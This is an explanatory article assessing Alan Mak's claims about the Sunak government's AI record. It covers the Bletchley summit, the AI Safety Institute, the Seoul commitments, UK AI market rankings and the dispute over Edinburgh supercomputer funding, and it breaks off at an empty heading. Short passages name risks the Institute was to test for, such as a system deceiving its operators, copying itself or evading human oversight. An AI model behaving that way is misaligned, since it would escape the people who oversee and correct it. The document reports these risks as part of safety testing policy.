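# Alan Mak's defence of the Sunak government's AI record and the Bletchley Park summit

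## What the Sunak government did on AI, and how Alan Mak came to defend it

Alan Mak has been the Conservative MP for Havant since 2015. From 5 November 2024 to 22 July 2025 he was also shadow secretary of state for science, innovation and technology, the opposition's lead spokesperson on those subjects. In that post he argued that the Conservative government of Rishi Sunak, prime minister from October 2022 to July 2024, had made the UK a leader in AI safety, and that the Labour government that followed was wasting what it had inherited. His argument rests largely on the first international AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, and on the AI Safety Institute, the state testing body that Sunak launched there.

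### Why Sunak called a summit

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In 2023 these were mostly large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Bard. They learn to predict the next word from huge quantities of text and pick up wider abilities in the process. In *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper for the summit, the UK government put the cost of developing the best models in the tens of millions of pounds and expected it to reach hundreds of millions or even billions. Spending more on a model improved its average performance fairly predictably, but nobody could reliably predict which new abilities it would have. The paper also acknowledged that some experts thought some of the risks were overstated.

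Matt Clifford, a technology investor and Sunak's representative for the summit, explained its timing to MPs a week afterwards, in evidence to the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee for *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023). OpenAI had finished GPT-4 in the summer of 2022, at a rumoured cost of about $60 million. Clifford expected the models due in 2024 to have 10 to 100 times that investment behind them and to be usable by a very broad range of people. He took safety to cover both who can get hold of dangerous capabilities and whether a system does what its user intended.

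On 26 October, in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) had warned that AI could make chemical and biological weapons easier to build and that, in the most unlikely but extreme case, humanity could lose control of it altogether, though he said this was not something to lose sleep over yet. He argued that the models were being tested only by the companies racing one another to build them, and that only governments could properly judge a threat to national security. He therefore announced a state institute to test models and proposed an international statement on the risks.

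### What the countries and companies agreed at Bletchley

About 150 people attended the summit, according to the UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). The government's list of confirmed attendees, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), included OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the Chinese firms Alibaba and Tencent, and critics of the industry such as the Algorithmic Justice League. Sunak had invited China despite objections, arguing that no serious strategy could ignore a leading AI power. According to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit* (2023), a Scottish National Party MP complained a week after the summit that ministers had excluded the devolved governments, and a Labour MP said the same of the creative industries. Michelle Donelan, the secretary of state for science, innovation and technology, replied that AI was not a devolved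 matter and that a two-day meeting could not include everyone.

On the first day, 28 countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union agreed the Bletchley Declaration. New Zealand joined in October 2024. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, describes a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, through deliberate misuse or failure of control, and names cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of special concern. The signatories resolved to "intensify and sustain" their cooperation on these risks, support an international network of safety research and keep talking. They also set an agenda of building shared scientific evidence and developing risk-based policies, each country in its own way and under its own laws.

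The Declaration's provisions on companies are softer. Developers of unusually powerful systems have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, which includes testing, and the signatories encourage "all relevant actors" to be open about their plans to measure, monitor and mitigate harmful capabilities. No country undertook to pass a law, and the text contains no risk thresholds, inspections or penalties. Donelan described a firmer commitment to the Commons, telling MPs that the countries had themselves "agreed to measure, monitor and mitigate" those capabilities. Clifford was more modest, telling the committee that the government had been obliged to keep the Declaration "relatively high-level". Clifford valued it as the first shared statement of what frontier AI was and what its risks were, backed by both the US and China.

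Ministers from the same countries then backed a "State of the Science" report led by Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing. Sunak took the idea from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Bengio's group was to summarise existing research without recommending policy, and it published an interim version in May 2024.

The agreement on testing came from a smaller meeting that Sunak chaired on the second day. Leaders and ministers from ten countries and the EU met Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. China did not take part. Clifford told the committee that this had always been the plan and was not the result of a dispute. He said that Chinese AI companies did not serve customers outside China, that western ones did not serve customers inside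 it, and that the session concerned intrusive security testing among countries that already trusted each other. A Chinese minister attended the parallel session on Bengio's report.

Sunak, in the *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), called the result "a landmark agreement" to test new models before their release. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement of the session's decisions, sets out the terms. Participants agreed that new models should be rigorously assessed both before and after deployment. Governments recognised that they had an "increasing role" in ensuring outside evaluations of models developed in their countries. They planned to invest in the staff and methods to do this and to share results where they safely could. According to the Chair's Summary, companies would support "appropriate independent evaluation and testing" of their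 next models. Neither *Safety Testing* nor the Chair's Summary gives a government the power to demand a model or stop a release.

Some of those present said at the time that voluntary commitments would not be enough. Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, welcomed them but said that they "will not be meaningful without more accountability", a comment the UK government included in its own press release, *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*. In late April 2024, Politico reported that three of four major developers had not yet given the Institute the pre-release access they had agreed to, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024).

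### How the Taskforce became the Institute

The British body that was to do this testing already existed as the Frontier AI Taskforce, which Sunak and Donelan had announced in April 2023 with £100 million in funding. The UK government made the Taskforce permanent as the AI Safety Institute (*Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, 2023). The Taskforce's researchers became the core of the new Institute, and Ian Hogarth stayed on as chair. The Taskforce's two other jobs, finding uses for AI in public services and strengthening the country's AI capabilities, stayed in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which Sunak had created in February 2023.

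The Institute's mission was "to minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI. It was to evaluate advanced systems, carry out basic safety research, and pass information between governments, companies, academics and the public. Its founders expected the first evaluations to cover four areas:

- capabilities that could help someone commit cybercrime, acquire weapons or run a disinformation campaign
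- effects on society, including bias, manipulation and damage to democracy
- the strength of a system's own safeguards
- abilities that might let a system escape human control, such as deceiving its operators or copying itself

The founding paper had already included both safety and security in the remit when Labour renamed the organisation the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

Ministers also said that the Institute was "not a regulator", would not certify any system as safe, and would take no responsibility for decisions to release one. It relied on companies to give it access to their models voluntarily. The leading companies had promised the Taskforce priority access, and the government said it would seek the same for the Institute. Ministers undertook to repeat the Taskforce's 2024–25 funding every year until the end of the decade, provided that the Institute could show a continuing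 need for it. Donelan left out that condition when she told the Commons that the government had "confirmed funding for the institute for the rest of the decade".

### Existing regulators and no AI bill

At home, Sunak's policy was to rely on existing regulators. In a March 2023 white paper, the government set out principles for each regulator to apply to AI in its own field, and said it expected to make "due regard" to those principles a legal duty. At the end of October, Sunak said, "The UK's answer is not to rush to regulate," and asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. The King's Speech that November, which listed the bills for the coming year, included no bill to create the duty.

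The second reason Donelan gave the Commons was that a bill would take about a year, while the next generation of models would arrive within six months. She conceded that "we will eventually have to legislate". The government faced pressure to move sooner from its own side as well as from Labour. Greg Clark, the Conservative chair of the science committee, warned that American and European rules might overtake Britain's and urged ministers to use the last chance before an election. For Labour, Matt Rodda welcomed the summit's announcements and supported the creation of the Institute, but asked what would happen if a new company never joined the voluntary scheme or an existing member left. Labour wanted binding regulation for the developers of the most powerful models. According to the Chair's Summary, several participants at Bletchley had also suggested that the voluntary commitments would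 need a legal footing "in due course".

The rest of the policy was spending. Donelan pointed to £900 million for an exascale supercomputer in Edinburgh, a machine able to do a billion billion calculations a second, and £300 million for the AI Research Resource, which is publicly funded computing capacity for UK researchers' AI work. In a written statement the same day, *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (UK Parliament, 2023), the department added £118 million for AI skills and a £100 million fund for AI in the life sciences.

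### The Seoul commitments

Shortly before Bletchley, seven companies had published their safety policies at the government's urging. The UK and South Korea co-hosted the next summit, in Seoul, on 21 and 22 May 2024. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments there, which made publishing such policies a commitment with a deadline. The UK government's announcement, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, lists the large American developers alongside Mistral AI from France, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China. Zhipu.ai thus accepted terms of a kind that China's government had not been asked to discuss at Bletchley.

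Each company undertook to publish a safety framework before the following summit, which took place in Paris in February 2025. A framework is a company's written policy for handling severe risks. Under the text that the document archive AGORA reproduces as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the company must:

1. assess the risks of a model before deploying it and, as appropriate, before and during training
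2. set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable
3. explain how it will keep risks below those thresholds
4. refrain from developing or deploying the model at all if it cannot

The text calls these "voluntary commitments". Companies define their own thresholds, with advice from their home governments "as appropriate", and judge for themselves whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Bengio welcomed the commitments and said that other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany them.

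Governments went a little further than at Bletchley, though in a smaller group. Leaders of ten countries and the EU issued *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to work towards shared risk thresholds, such as for models that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons or that could evade human oversight. China took part in the discussions, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, but did not sign.

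More organisations had joined the company commitments by February 2025, when the UK government updated its page on the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The frameworks that followed vary in quality. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assesses twelve of them and concludes that vague wording makes it hard to tell whether companies have kept their commitments. A company that adopted every leading practice already in use among its peers would score 54 per cent, three times the median.

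### Mak's own part

Mak was working on technology policy well before the Sunak government. In 2016 he founded and chaired the all-party parliamentary group on the Fourth Industrial Revolution. Such groups are informal associations of MPs and peers from different parties, with no official powers. Klaus Schwab of the World Economic Forum popularised the term "Fourth Industrial Revolution", which treats AI, robotics, biotechnology and related inventions as a fourth great economic upheaval, after steam, electricity and computing. In 2018 Mak wrote a report on modernising the National Health Service for the Centre for Policy Studies, a centre-right think tank, and introduced a private member's bill to ban fax machines and pagers from the service. Both projects aimed to get public services to adopt new technology, a quite different task from testing frontier models for dangerous capabilities.

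Mak was a backbencher when the Sunak government did nearly all of its work on AI. He had been a government whip and then, from July to September 2022, Exchequer Secretary, a junior Treasury post. He then spent eighteen months on the back benches, during which the government created DSIT, published the white paper, set up the Taskforce, held the Bletchley summit and launched the Institute. Mak returned to office on 26 March 2024 as a junior minister in both the Department for Business and Trade and the Cabinet Office, responsible for industry, economic security and the unit that screens investments for national security risks. He was a minister when the Seoul summit met, but not in DSIT, and Donelan led for the UK at the ministers' session.

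The Conservatives lost the general election of July 2024, though Mak held Havant by 92 votes. After four months as a shadow Treasury minister, he took over the science and technology brief from Andrew Griffith under the party's new leader, Kemi Badenoch. Mak had been a minister for the Sunak government's last hundred days. He formally shared responsibility for its AI policy in that time, because the convention of collective responsibility requires ministers to stand by all of their government's decisions in public, but he never held an office responsible for making that policy. From the opposition front bench, he defended his colleagues' work as a party spokesperson. The strength of his case depends on the public record of that work, not on anything he saw or did at Bletchley.

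## What Mak claimed for the Conservatives

Mak, appointed fifteen days earlier, first questioned Peter Kyle, Labour's secretary of state for science, innovation and technology, in the Commons on 20 November 2024. He said the Conservatives were "proud" to have created DSIT and that he was "glad that Labour is following our agenda". He also said that Britain under the last government had had more billion-dollar tech start-ups than France and Germany combined, a comparison he repeated for months. He did not mention AI, and AI safety does not appear until the new year in Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions* (2025), which gathers his Commons exchanges on the brief from the official record.

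Six days later ConservativeHome, a website for party members and supporters, published Mak's first article in the post. The Conservative record he described consisted of the start-ups, a £20 billion research target met early, a 30 per cent rise in business research spending, £520 million for the life sciences, a semiconductor strategy, faster broadband and a permanent tax break for business investment. His five aims for the brief were to make Britain the best place to start a technology company, a centre for research, a magnet for private investment, a lightly regulated economy and a quick adopter of new technology. He mentioned neither the summit nor the Institute, though the government had launched both only a year before.

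Mak cited the summit on 13 January 2025, when Kyle presented the AI Opportunities Action Plan to the Commons. Matt Clifford, who had been Sunak's representative for Bletchley, had written the plan, and Labour accepted all 50 of its recommendations. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Opportunities Action Plan* (2025) records that Mak credited the Conservatives with holding the first AI safety summit and said that they had "delivered the world's third largest AI market". He said this had fostered an environment in which Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, won a Nobel prize. He also claimed credit for the Incubator for AI, a team that builds AI tools for government, and for a chatbot on the gov.uk website.

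Keir Starmer, the Labour prime minister, had said that day that Britain started from a "position of strength" in AI, and Mak told MPs that "even" Starmer admitted it. The next day, Mak presented the remark as praise for Conservative policies in *Labour is squandering Britain's lead on the AI revolution*, an article in the London business newspaper City AM. The only words he quoted from Starmer were "position of strength". The article does not mention the summit.

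Mak made his fullest claim about safety on 12 February 2025, in a debate on the Data (Use and Access) Bill, when he said the Conservatives had "led the way on developing safe AI" through the first summit and the AI Safety Institute. He had just told the House about the start-ups and Britain's rank as the third largest AI "ecosystem". In July, shortly before he left the post, he wrote another ConservativeHome article, *Labour's record on science and technology is simply a year of failure* (Mak, 2025), which described a "golden inheritance" that included "a world-leading position on AI safety".

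He returned to the site in December 2025, after leaving the shadow cabinet, with an article about electricity supply for data centres. Mak no longer mentioned safety, but wrote that thanks to the Conservatives, Britain led Europe in AI start-ups per head and was "third only to the US and China" globally.

### Safety as evidence of national leadership

Mak treated the summit and the Institute as national achievements, like the number of start-ups. He credited them with being first, but didn't say what the summit had agreed or what the Institute had found in the models it tested. His three ConservativeHome articles and two City AM articles mention AI safety in only one phrase, at the end of a list.

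Mak did not name the Bletchley Declaration in those articles or in his Commons exchanges with the department between November 2024 and June 2025, and there is no known statement elsewhere in which he did. The omission is odd, because the Declaration would have helped him. Donelan put it first when she listed the summit's results for MPs in November 2023, calling it an "unprecedented agreement", according to Hansard. Both the United States and China signed it, which is better evidence of diplomatic leadership than holding the summit.

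Labour replied to the claim about safety by arguing that the Conservatives had dwelt on it too much. In UKTN's *UK AI minister blasts Tories for tech fear mongering* (2025), Feryal Clark, the minister for AI, accused Sunak's government of spending "far too much time talking about doomsday scenarios" and so distracting the public from the technology's benefits. That may be a fair criticism of Sunak, who had spoken of losing control of AI altogether, but it hardly applies to Mak, who never described a danger from frontier models in any of these speeches and articles.

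### Regulation as a last resort

Mak was more consistent about regulation, at least until the summer of 2025. In November 2024 he praised the Sunak government for making it "a last resort, not a first choice", and he repeated the phrase in January. His usual example of the wrong approach was the EU's AI Act. *The future of UK AI regulation*, by the law firm Kennedys, describes the Act as the first comprehensive legal framework for AI across all sectors, with risk-based obligations on matters such as technical robustness, transparency and human oversight. Mak called it "prescriptive, anti-innovation" and counted Britain's absence from it as "a Brexit benefit". In the Commons he asked Kyle to rule out aligning British rules with it.

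Mak told MPs that the Conservatives had "kept Britain out" of the EU regime. Britain had left the EU before the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, so the Conservatives' achievement was choosing not to copy it. British companies that sell AI systems in the EU must still comply with the Act.

In May 2025, Mak called for a statutory "UK Innovation Principle" in *London needs the Conservatives to restore its tech crown*. It would oblige regulators to weigh the economic and social benefits of a new technology against its risks, "rather than defaulting to precautionary bans or burdensome approvals". He wanted Parliament to pass it in the next session.

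The duty would fall only on regulators, so it would not require an AI company to test a model or show it to anyone, or affect the Institute, which is not a regulator. The "due regard" duty that the Sunak government had once planned had a different emphasis. The 2022 version of its principles included safety, fairness and a route to redress, according to the International Trade Administration's *United Kingdom Artificial Intelligence Market 2023* (2023).

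Labour was already moving in Mak's direction. Clifford's plan, which ministers had accepted four months earlier, recommended a more centralised system if existing regulators did too little to promote innovation, according to Pinsent Masons' *UK AI action plan provides for shift in regulatory approach*. The King's Speech of May 2026 then included a Regulating for Growth Bill. *UK sets out Bill to speed AI regulation & sandboxes* (Bacudo, 2026) reports that the bill would let government departments revise or repeal rules they considered outdated or burdensome. Its purpose is much the same as that of Mak's principle, though it does not adopt the principle itself.

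On his website in July 2025, Alan Mak (2025) listed "AI Bill delayed by at least another year" among twelve Labour failures, and a week later on ConservativeHome he called such a bill "crucial for setting standards". This is hard to reconcile with his other statements, including his warning eight months earlier that Labour might regulate the AI sector "to oblivion". A short bill on standards could be compatible with light regulation, but Mak did not say what he wanted the bill to contain. He may simply have been criticising Labour for breaking a promise.

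### Can a government lead on safety without licensing companies?

Mak never explained at any length how his dislike of regulation fits with his pride in the summit and the Institute. The Sunak government did, calling its policy "strongly pro-innovation and pro-safety" in the foreword to *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, its response to the consultation on the 2023 white paper.

The case for combining the two is roughly that the gravest risks come from a handful of models that few companies can afford to build, so a state can send expert testers to those companies and leave thousands of smaller AI firms alone. If it licensed models instead, officials would have to decide in advance what made one safe enough, without knowing what it would be able to do. Testing gives the government the knowledge it would need to write a sensible law later. The same restraint helps abroad. China,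 the United States and the EU could all sign the Declaration because it let each make its own rules.

There is more evidence for Britain's influence than Mak used. Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) traces the international scientific report on AI safety to Britain's initiative at Bletchley. It also credits the UK with helping to build consensus for the first treaty on AI, a convention of the Council of Europe, the human rights organisation to which Britain still belongs. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for data science and AI, had worked with the Council since 2020 on HUDERIA, a method for assessing the effects of AI systems, which the Council adopted. The treaty shows that Britain could bring states together, but it supports only half of Mak's argument because the purpose was to write binding law.

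The main objection is that the government cannot compel companies to take part in voluntary testing. PoliticsHome (2024) reported that the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI and data on society, wanted legislation to follow the Bletchley agreements. The reported delays in giving the AI Safety Institute early access to models support this objection, and the Innovation Principle would give ministers no new power to deal with them.

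Some Conservatives reject the choice Mak offers between regulation and innovation. Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer who introduced a private member's bill on AI regulation in 2023 and again after the election, told a London audience that the choice was a "false dichotomy". Fortune quotes him as saying that "right-size regulation" is good for innovators and investors as well as citizens.

Britain can still be said to have led despite this objection, because a government can be ahead of others in understanding a risk and in getting them to discuss it without having the power to stop it. But the objection does count against Mak's wording in February 2025, because the Institute does not develop AI and cannot make companies develop it safely. "Led the way on testing AI" would have been accurate.

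### The two "firsts"

Bletchley was the first AI safety summit. The AI Security Institute calls it that on its website, in *First AI Safety Summit*, and Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI independently does the same in *Global AI Power Rankings* (2024). Governments had met to discuss AI before, including its military uses in The Hague in February 2023, but not the safety of frontier models in general.

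The claim about the Institute is also sound, though by a narrower margin. The Sunak government described it as the first government-backed organisation of its kind in the world. The United States announced its own institute on 1 November 2023, during the summit and six days after Sunak announced the British one. But Britain was in practice months ahead, because the Taskforce from which the Institute grew was already at work.

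### What "third largest" measures

Mak gave no source for the claim that Britain has the world's third largest AI market. He called it a "market" in January 2025 and an "ecosystem" from February. Labour did not dispute the ranking, and Kyle made the same claim in his foreword to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), published on the day Mak first made it in the Commons.

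The sources that repeat the claim agree on the rank but differ widely on the size of the market. The International Trade Administration, part of the US Commerce Department, put the British market at over $21 billion in 2023 without explaining how it calculated this. The New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade's *Opportunities in the UK's fast growing AI market* (2025) gives over £72 billion for 2024. One year's growth cannot plausibly account for the difference, so the two figures presumably measure different things.

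Tech Nation's *UK AI Sector Spotlight 2025* (2025) is clearer about its method. The organisation, which supports British start-ups, added up the valuations of AI companies founded since 1990 and got $230 billion, behind only the US and China and more than Germany and France combined. Just over half of that, $118 billion, is Arm, a chip designer founded in 1990 whose value owes little to any recent AI policy. Excluding publicly listed companies, the British sector is still more than 55 per cent larger than its nearest European rival.

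Britain also ranked third for private AI investment in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Investors put $5.9 billion into British AI companies, compared with $12.4 billion in China and $285.9 billion in the United States. France was fourth, with $4.4 billion. The figures leave out state funding, which is large in China. Britain came second in the number of newly funded AI companies, with 172 to China's 161.

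Mak's later claim about start-ups per head is weaker. Switzerland had 34 newly funded AI companies in the same count, or nearly four per million people, compared with about two and a half in Britain. A count of all existing start-ups might favour Britain, but Mak did not say which count he meant.

Broader rankings are less stable. Stanford's Global Vibrancy Tool combines 42 indicators, from research papers to patents, and its November 2024 edition placed Britain third of 36 countries. In the next edition Britain came fifth, also behind India and South Korea, with a score of 16.64 to the United States' 78.60, according to Outlook Business' *India Ranks Third Globally in Most Vibrant AI Hub*. That edition described fifth as an improvement on sixth in 2023, although the earlier edition had used 2023 data and placed Britain third. The change therefore reflects the choice of indicators more than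 anything either party did. "Third largest" was a fair summary of valuations and investment when Mak said it, but it does not show that Conservative policy "delivered" the position.

### The Nobel prize

Hassabis shared the 2024 Nobel prize in chemistry for AlphaFold, a DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins. DeepMind unveiled the prize-winning version in 2020, two years before Sunak became prime minister and three years before the summit, so neither his premiership nor the summit could have contributed to it. But Mak spoke of "fostering an environment", which is a looser claim than credit for the prize itself. The Conservatives had governed since 2010, at first in coalition, a period that covers nearly all of DeepMind's history.

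But DeepMind had been American-owned for most of that time. The AI Now Institute notes that Google bought it, then a London start-up, in January 2014. Google also paid for the years of research behind AlphaFold. In her foreword to the Tech Nation report, Carolyn Dawson, the chief executive of Tech Nation's parent company, cites DeepMind as an example of what Britain does badly, because it is one of the "homegrown AI champions" that had to turn to the United States for investment and a buyer.

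## The charge that Labour wasted its inheritance

On 13 January 2025 Mak told the Commons that Labour was "already squandering" Britain's position in AI. According to Hansard (2025), he blamed a £1.3 billion cut to computing projects, a rise in employers' National Insurance, and the AI Opportunities Action Plan, which he considered late, unfunded and "drenched in Labour gobbledegook". A month later he accused the government of "eight acts of harm" against science and technology.

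Five of the eight acts, which Alan Mak (2025) also listed on his website, concern AI: the Action Plan, the Edinburgh supercomputer, the AI Research Resource, Starmer's absence from the Paris summit, and copyright. The others are the tax rise, the loss of a £450 million AstraZeneca investment in Merseyside, and the end of plans for a National Maths Academy. Mak counts the supercomputer and the Research Resource separately, though Labour dropped both at the same time. The charge that Labour had "aligned Britain" with the EU on copyright was premature, because ministers were still consulting on whether AI companies could train on creative work unless its owners opted out. According to Parallel Parliament, Kyle twice asked Mak whether he supported the opt-out, and Mak replied that he was not in government.

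### What Labour dropped

The £1.3 billion consisted of £800 million for the exascale supercomputer and £500 million for the AI Research Resource. In August 2024, a month after the election, the BBC News article *Government shelves £1.3bn UK tech and AI plans* reported that Labour would not go ahead with either. DSIT said that the Conservatives had promised the money but never allocated it in the department's budget. The trade body techUK warned that Britain would lose out to other countries unless ministers made new proposals quickly.

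ITPro's *£1.3 billion in funding for AI and tech projects scrapped by government* explained that the £500 million was an addition to the Research Resource. Labour kept the scheme's first two machines, in Bristol and Cambridge. In an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Lord Vallance, the science minister, said the two machines would increase the country's AI computing capacity thirtyfold. Mak was right that Labour had scrapped £500 million, but he did not mention that the Resource had survived.

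In his defence, Kyle told the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee on 5 November 2024 that there had been nothing to cut (*Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology (non-inquiry session)*, 2024). He said nobody had been able to show him "a single piece of paper" from his department confirming the funding. He could have taken the money from the rest of his budget, tried to find more, or carried on talking about the project without admitting that it had no money. He told the peers he had found himself apologising to people who had believed the promise, even though the decision was not his.

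He was harsher with Mak in January. "That project never existed, because the money never existed," he said, and called the promise a "fraud committed on the scientific community". He said that if the Conservatives had cared about the supercomputer, they would have taken the basic step of allocating the money.

### Was the supercomputer "fully funded"?

A government project can be "funded" in several senses. A chancellor may announce in a Budget speech how much the government intends to spend on it. The Treasury must then put the money into a department's budget, usually through a multi-year spending review. Before officials commit the money, they must also write a business case setting out what the project will cost and achieve, and get it approved. *DSIT's investment in research infrastructure* (2026), a report by the National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog, describes this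 last step for large research facilities. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the state body that distributes most public research money, must approve the business case, and DSIT and the Treasury may also have to approve it for larger sums.

The Conservatives took the first step. Jeremy Hunt, then chancellor, announced £900 million for exascale computing and AI in March 2023. In his talk *National Supercomputing* (2025), Mark Parsons, who directs EPCC, the University of Edinburgh's supercomputing centre, says that UKRI began its formal approvals that month and that work followed on revising the business case and preparing to buy the machine. The government confirmed Edinburgh as the site in October 2023. Parsons's timeline shows no final approval before Labour shelved the project.

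Most of the spending would almost certainly have come after March 2025, when the budgets set by the 2021 spending review ran out. The Treasury can commit money beyond a review period, but it rarely does. In 2026 the National Audit Office found only two DSIT programmes with such a commitment.

Andrew Griffith, Mak's predecessor as shadow secretary of state and a former minister in the department, answered for the Conservatives in August 2024. He told the BBC that officials had told ministers when the election was called that the department would probably underspend its budget that year. In The Independent's *Government cuts £1.3bn of UK tech and AI funding*, he said that the Conservatives had raised public research spending to a record £20 billion for 2024–25, which had benefited both AI and exascale computing, and had promised another 10 per cent in their manifesto.

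That last statement comes closest to a claim that the money was in the budget, but Griffith gave no figure for Edinburgh. One year's underspend could not pay for a machine that takes several years to buy, install and run. The manifesto promise depended on winning the election.

On 14 May 2025 Mak told Kyle that the Conservatives had "fully funded" the project. Kyle replied that "not a single letter" had come to his department from the Treasury, and Mak said that the project was fully funded "and the Secretary of State knows it". Mak cited no document or budget line in either question, as Westminster Brief reproduces them. He did not produce a letter, though a single one would have proved Kyle wrong and Kyle could hardly prove that none existed.

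The officials who appeared with Kyle before select committees did not settle the matter. The two directors-general who joined him at the Lords session neither confirmed nor contradicted his account. Sarah Munby, the department's most senior civil servant, appeared with him before MPs on 3 December 2024, but the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Work of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2024) shows the session ran out of time before reaching infrastructure.

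The National Audit Office provides the best independent evidence, and it counts against Mak. Its auditors write that until 2025, DSIT and its predecessors "did not fund" the leap in supercomputing that several reviews had recommended since 2020. They describe the Conservative scheme as a proposal that the government cancelled in 2024 because of "short-term affordability challenges".

But Kyle was wrong to say that the project had never existed. It had a site and a detailed design with 24,000 graphics processors, the chips that do most of the computing in such machines. The university had already spent £31 million on a building for it. On the available evidence, the project lacked only the money to buy the computer. By his own account, Kyle could have cut something else to pay for it. Mak's charge would have been easier to defend if he had said that Labour inherited a well-prepared project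 and chose not to fund it.

### The money returns

Mak demanded in City AM in May 2025 that the coming Spending Review "immediately reinstate" the supercomputer's funding, calling this "the bare minimum required to remain competitive". On 11 June Rachel Reeves, the chancellor, committed up to £750 million to a new national supercomputer at Edinburgh. Computer Weekly's *UK government recommits to Edinburgh supercomputer plan with £750m funding pledge* called it "a very similar initiative" to the one Labour had dropped ten months earlier. Mak did not raise the reversal at the department's Commons questions two weeks later, where both his questions were about children's safety online.

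The AI Research Resource also received its funding. Parallel Parliament's *University of Edinburgh* (2025) reproduces a written answer of 3 July in which Vallance said that the government had committed £1 billion to expanding public AI computing capacity twentyfold by 2030. He listed the Edinburgh machine separately and pointed out that exascale computing has many uses besides AI.

Labour has therefore promised more than the £1.3 billion it dropped, though the old and new sums for Edinburgh may not cover the same things. The £750 million includes building the system, running it for five years and an allowance for unexpected costs. UKRI put the computer itself at £300 million to £330 million in its procurement notice. The National Audit Office expects the new computer to be much faster than ARCHER2, the current national supercomputer, also at Edinburgh, but to reach exascale performance only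 in the best case.

The delay will also leave researchers temporarily without a main national machine. In March 2026 the auditors expected ARCHER2 to close that November and its successor to start 13 months later, in December 2027. UKRI hoped to limit the disruption with smaller computers at Edinburgh, Birmingham, Cambridge and University College London. The University of Edinburgh's *‘Step-change’ for UK’s digital horsepower* reported that these were expected to be running by autumn 2026.

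Labour is responsible for only part of this delay. A working group had drafted a business case for an exascale machine by August 2019, but the Conservative government did not approve one. Official reviews in 2021 and 2023 called for a published plan to replace ageing systems, but none appeared until July 2025. By then the United States had built three exascale machines, and Germany was about to open one. Labour's cancellation added ten months to a delay that had already lasted about five years. The wait has at least brought better chips, and Parsons expected an exascale machine to need no more than half as many processors as the cancelled design. He wanted Britain to aim for twice exascale performance.

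Construction at Edinburgh began in June 2026. According to EPCC's *UK's £750m supercomputer milestone as turf cut in Edinburgh* (2026), the site is due to be completed in autumn 2027, and researchers should be able to use the machine from early 2028. Emran Mian, Munby's successor, told MPs in the Public Accounts Committee's *Investment in research infrastructure* (2026) that DSIT had over £1 billion to spend on the Research Resource in the current review period. He said the department wanted a system that could take different kinds of chips, so that young British chip companies could win their first large customer. By the end of June 2026, both projects had money, but the supercomputer was still under construction and the expansion of the Research Resource had years to run.

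### The Action Plan

Mak said that Clifford had finished the Action Plan in September 2024 and that the government had meant to publish it in November. Kyle did not dispute this. He had told the Lords committee on 5 November that the plan would appear "shortly", and it appeared ten weeks later. Mak also suggested that ministers had timed its publication to distract from Reeves's difficulties, but gave no evidence.

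Mak began by thanking Clifford, whom he had known for years, and cited Clifford's support for the supercomputer and the Research Resource. He then mocked phrases in the plan such as "mission delivery boards" and "local trusted intermediaries" as Labour jargon. Kyle pointed out that the words were Clifford's, and said that somebody who respected Clifford would not attack his report. But some of the vocabulary was Labour's, since "missions" was the government's name for its five main aims.

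Mak's complaint about money was better founded, and Kyle's point about authorship did not answer it, because the government was responsible for paying for the plan. Kyle had promised the Lords committee that his proposals on computing would be "fully costed, fully funded", but in January he announced the twentyfold expansion without giving its cost. He cited £14 billion of new private investment, but did not answer when Mak asked which existing projects would lose money to pay for the 50 recommendations. Much as Kyle accused the Conservatives of doing, Labour announced computers before showing how it would pay for them. It did find the money five months later, whereas the Conservatives apparently had not done so in the 16 months between Hunt's announcement and the election.

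The claim that the plan created "two new quangos and more red tape" is weak. A quango is a public body that works at arm's length from ministers. One was the AI Energy Council, which Kyle and the energy secretary were setting up to advise on powering data centres. The other was presumably a new government team to help promising British AI companies get computing power, data and staff. As Kyle described them, neither would regulate anyone. In May, Mak wrote that the plan offered "lofty commitments about ethics and regulation". This is an odd description, because the plan's main proposals, as Kyle presented them, were for computing power, data centres, energy and skills.

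### National Insurance

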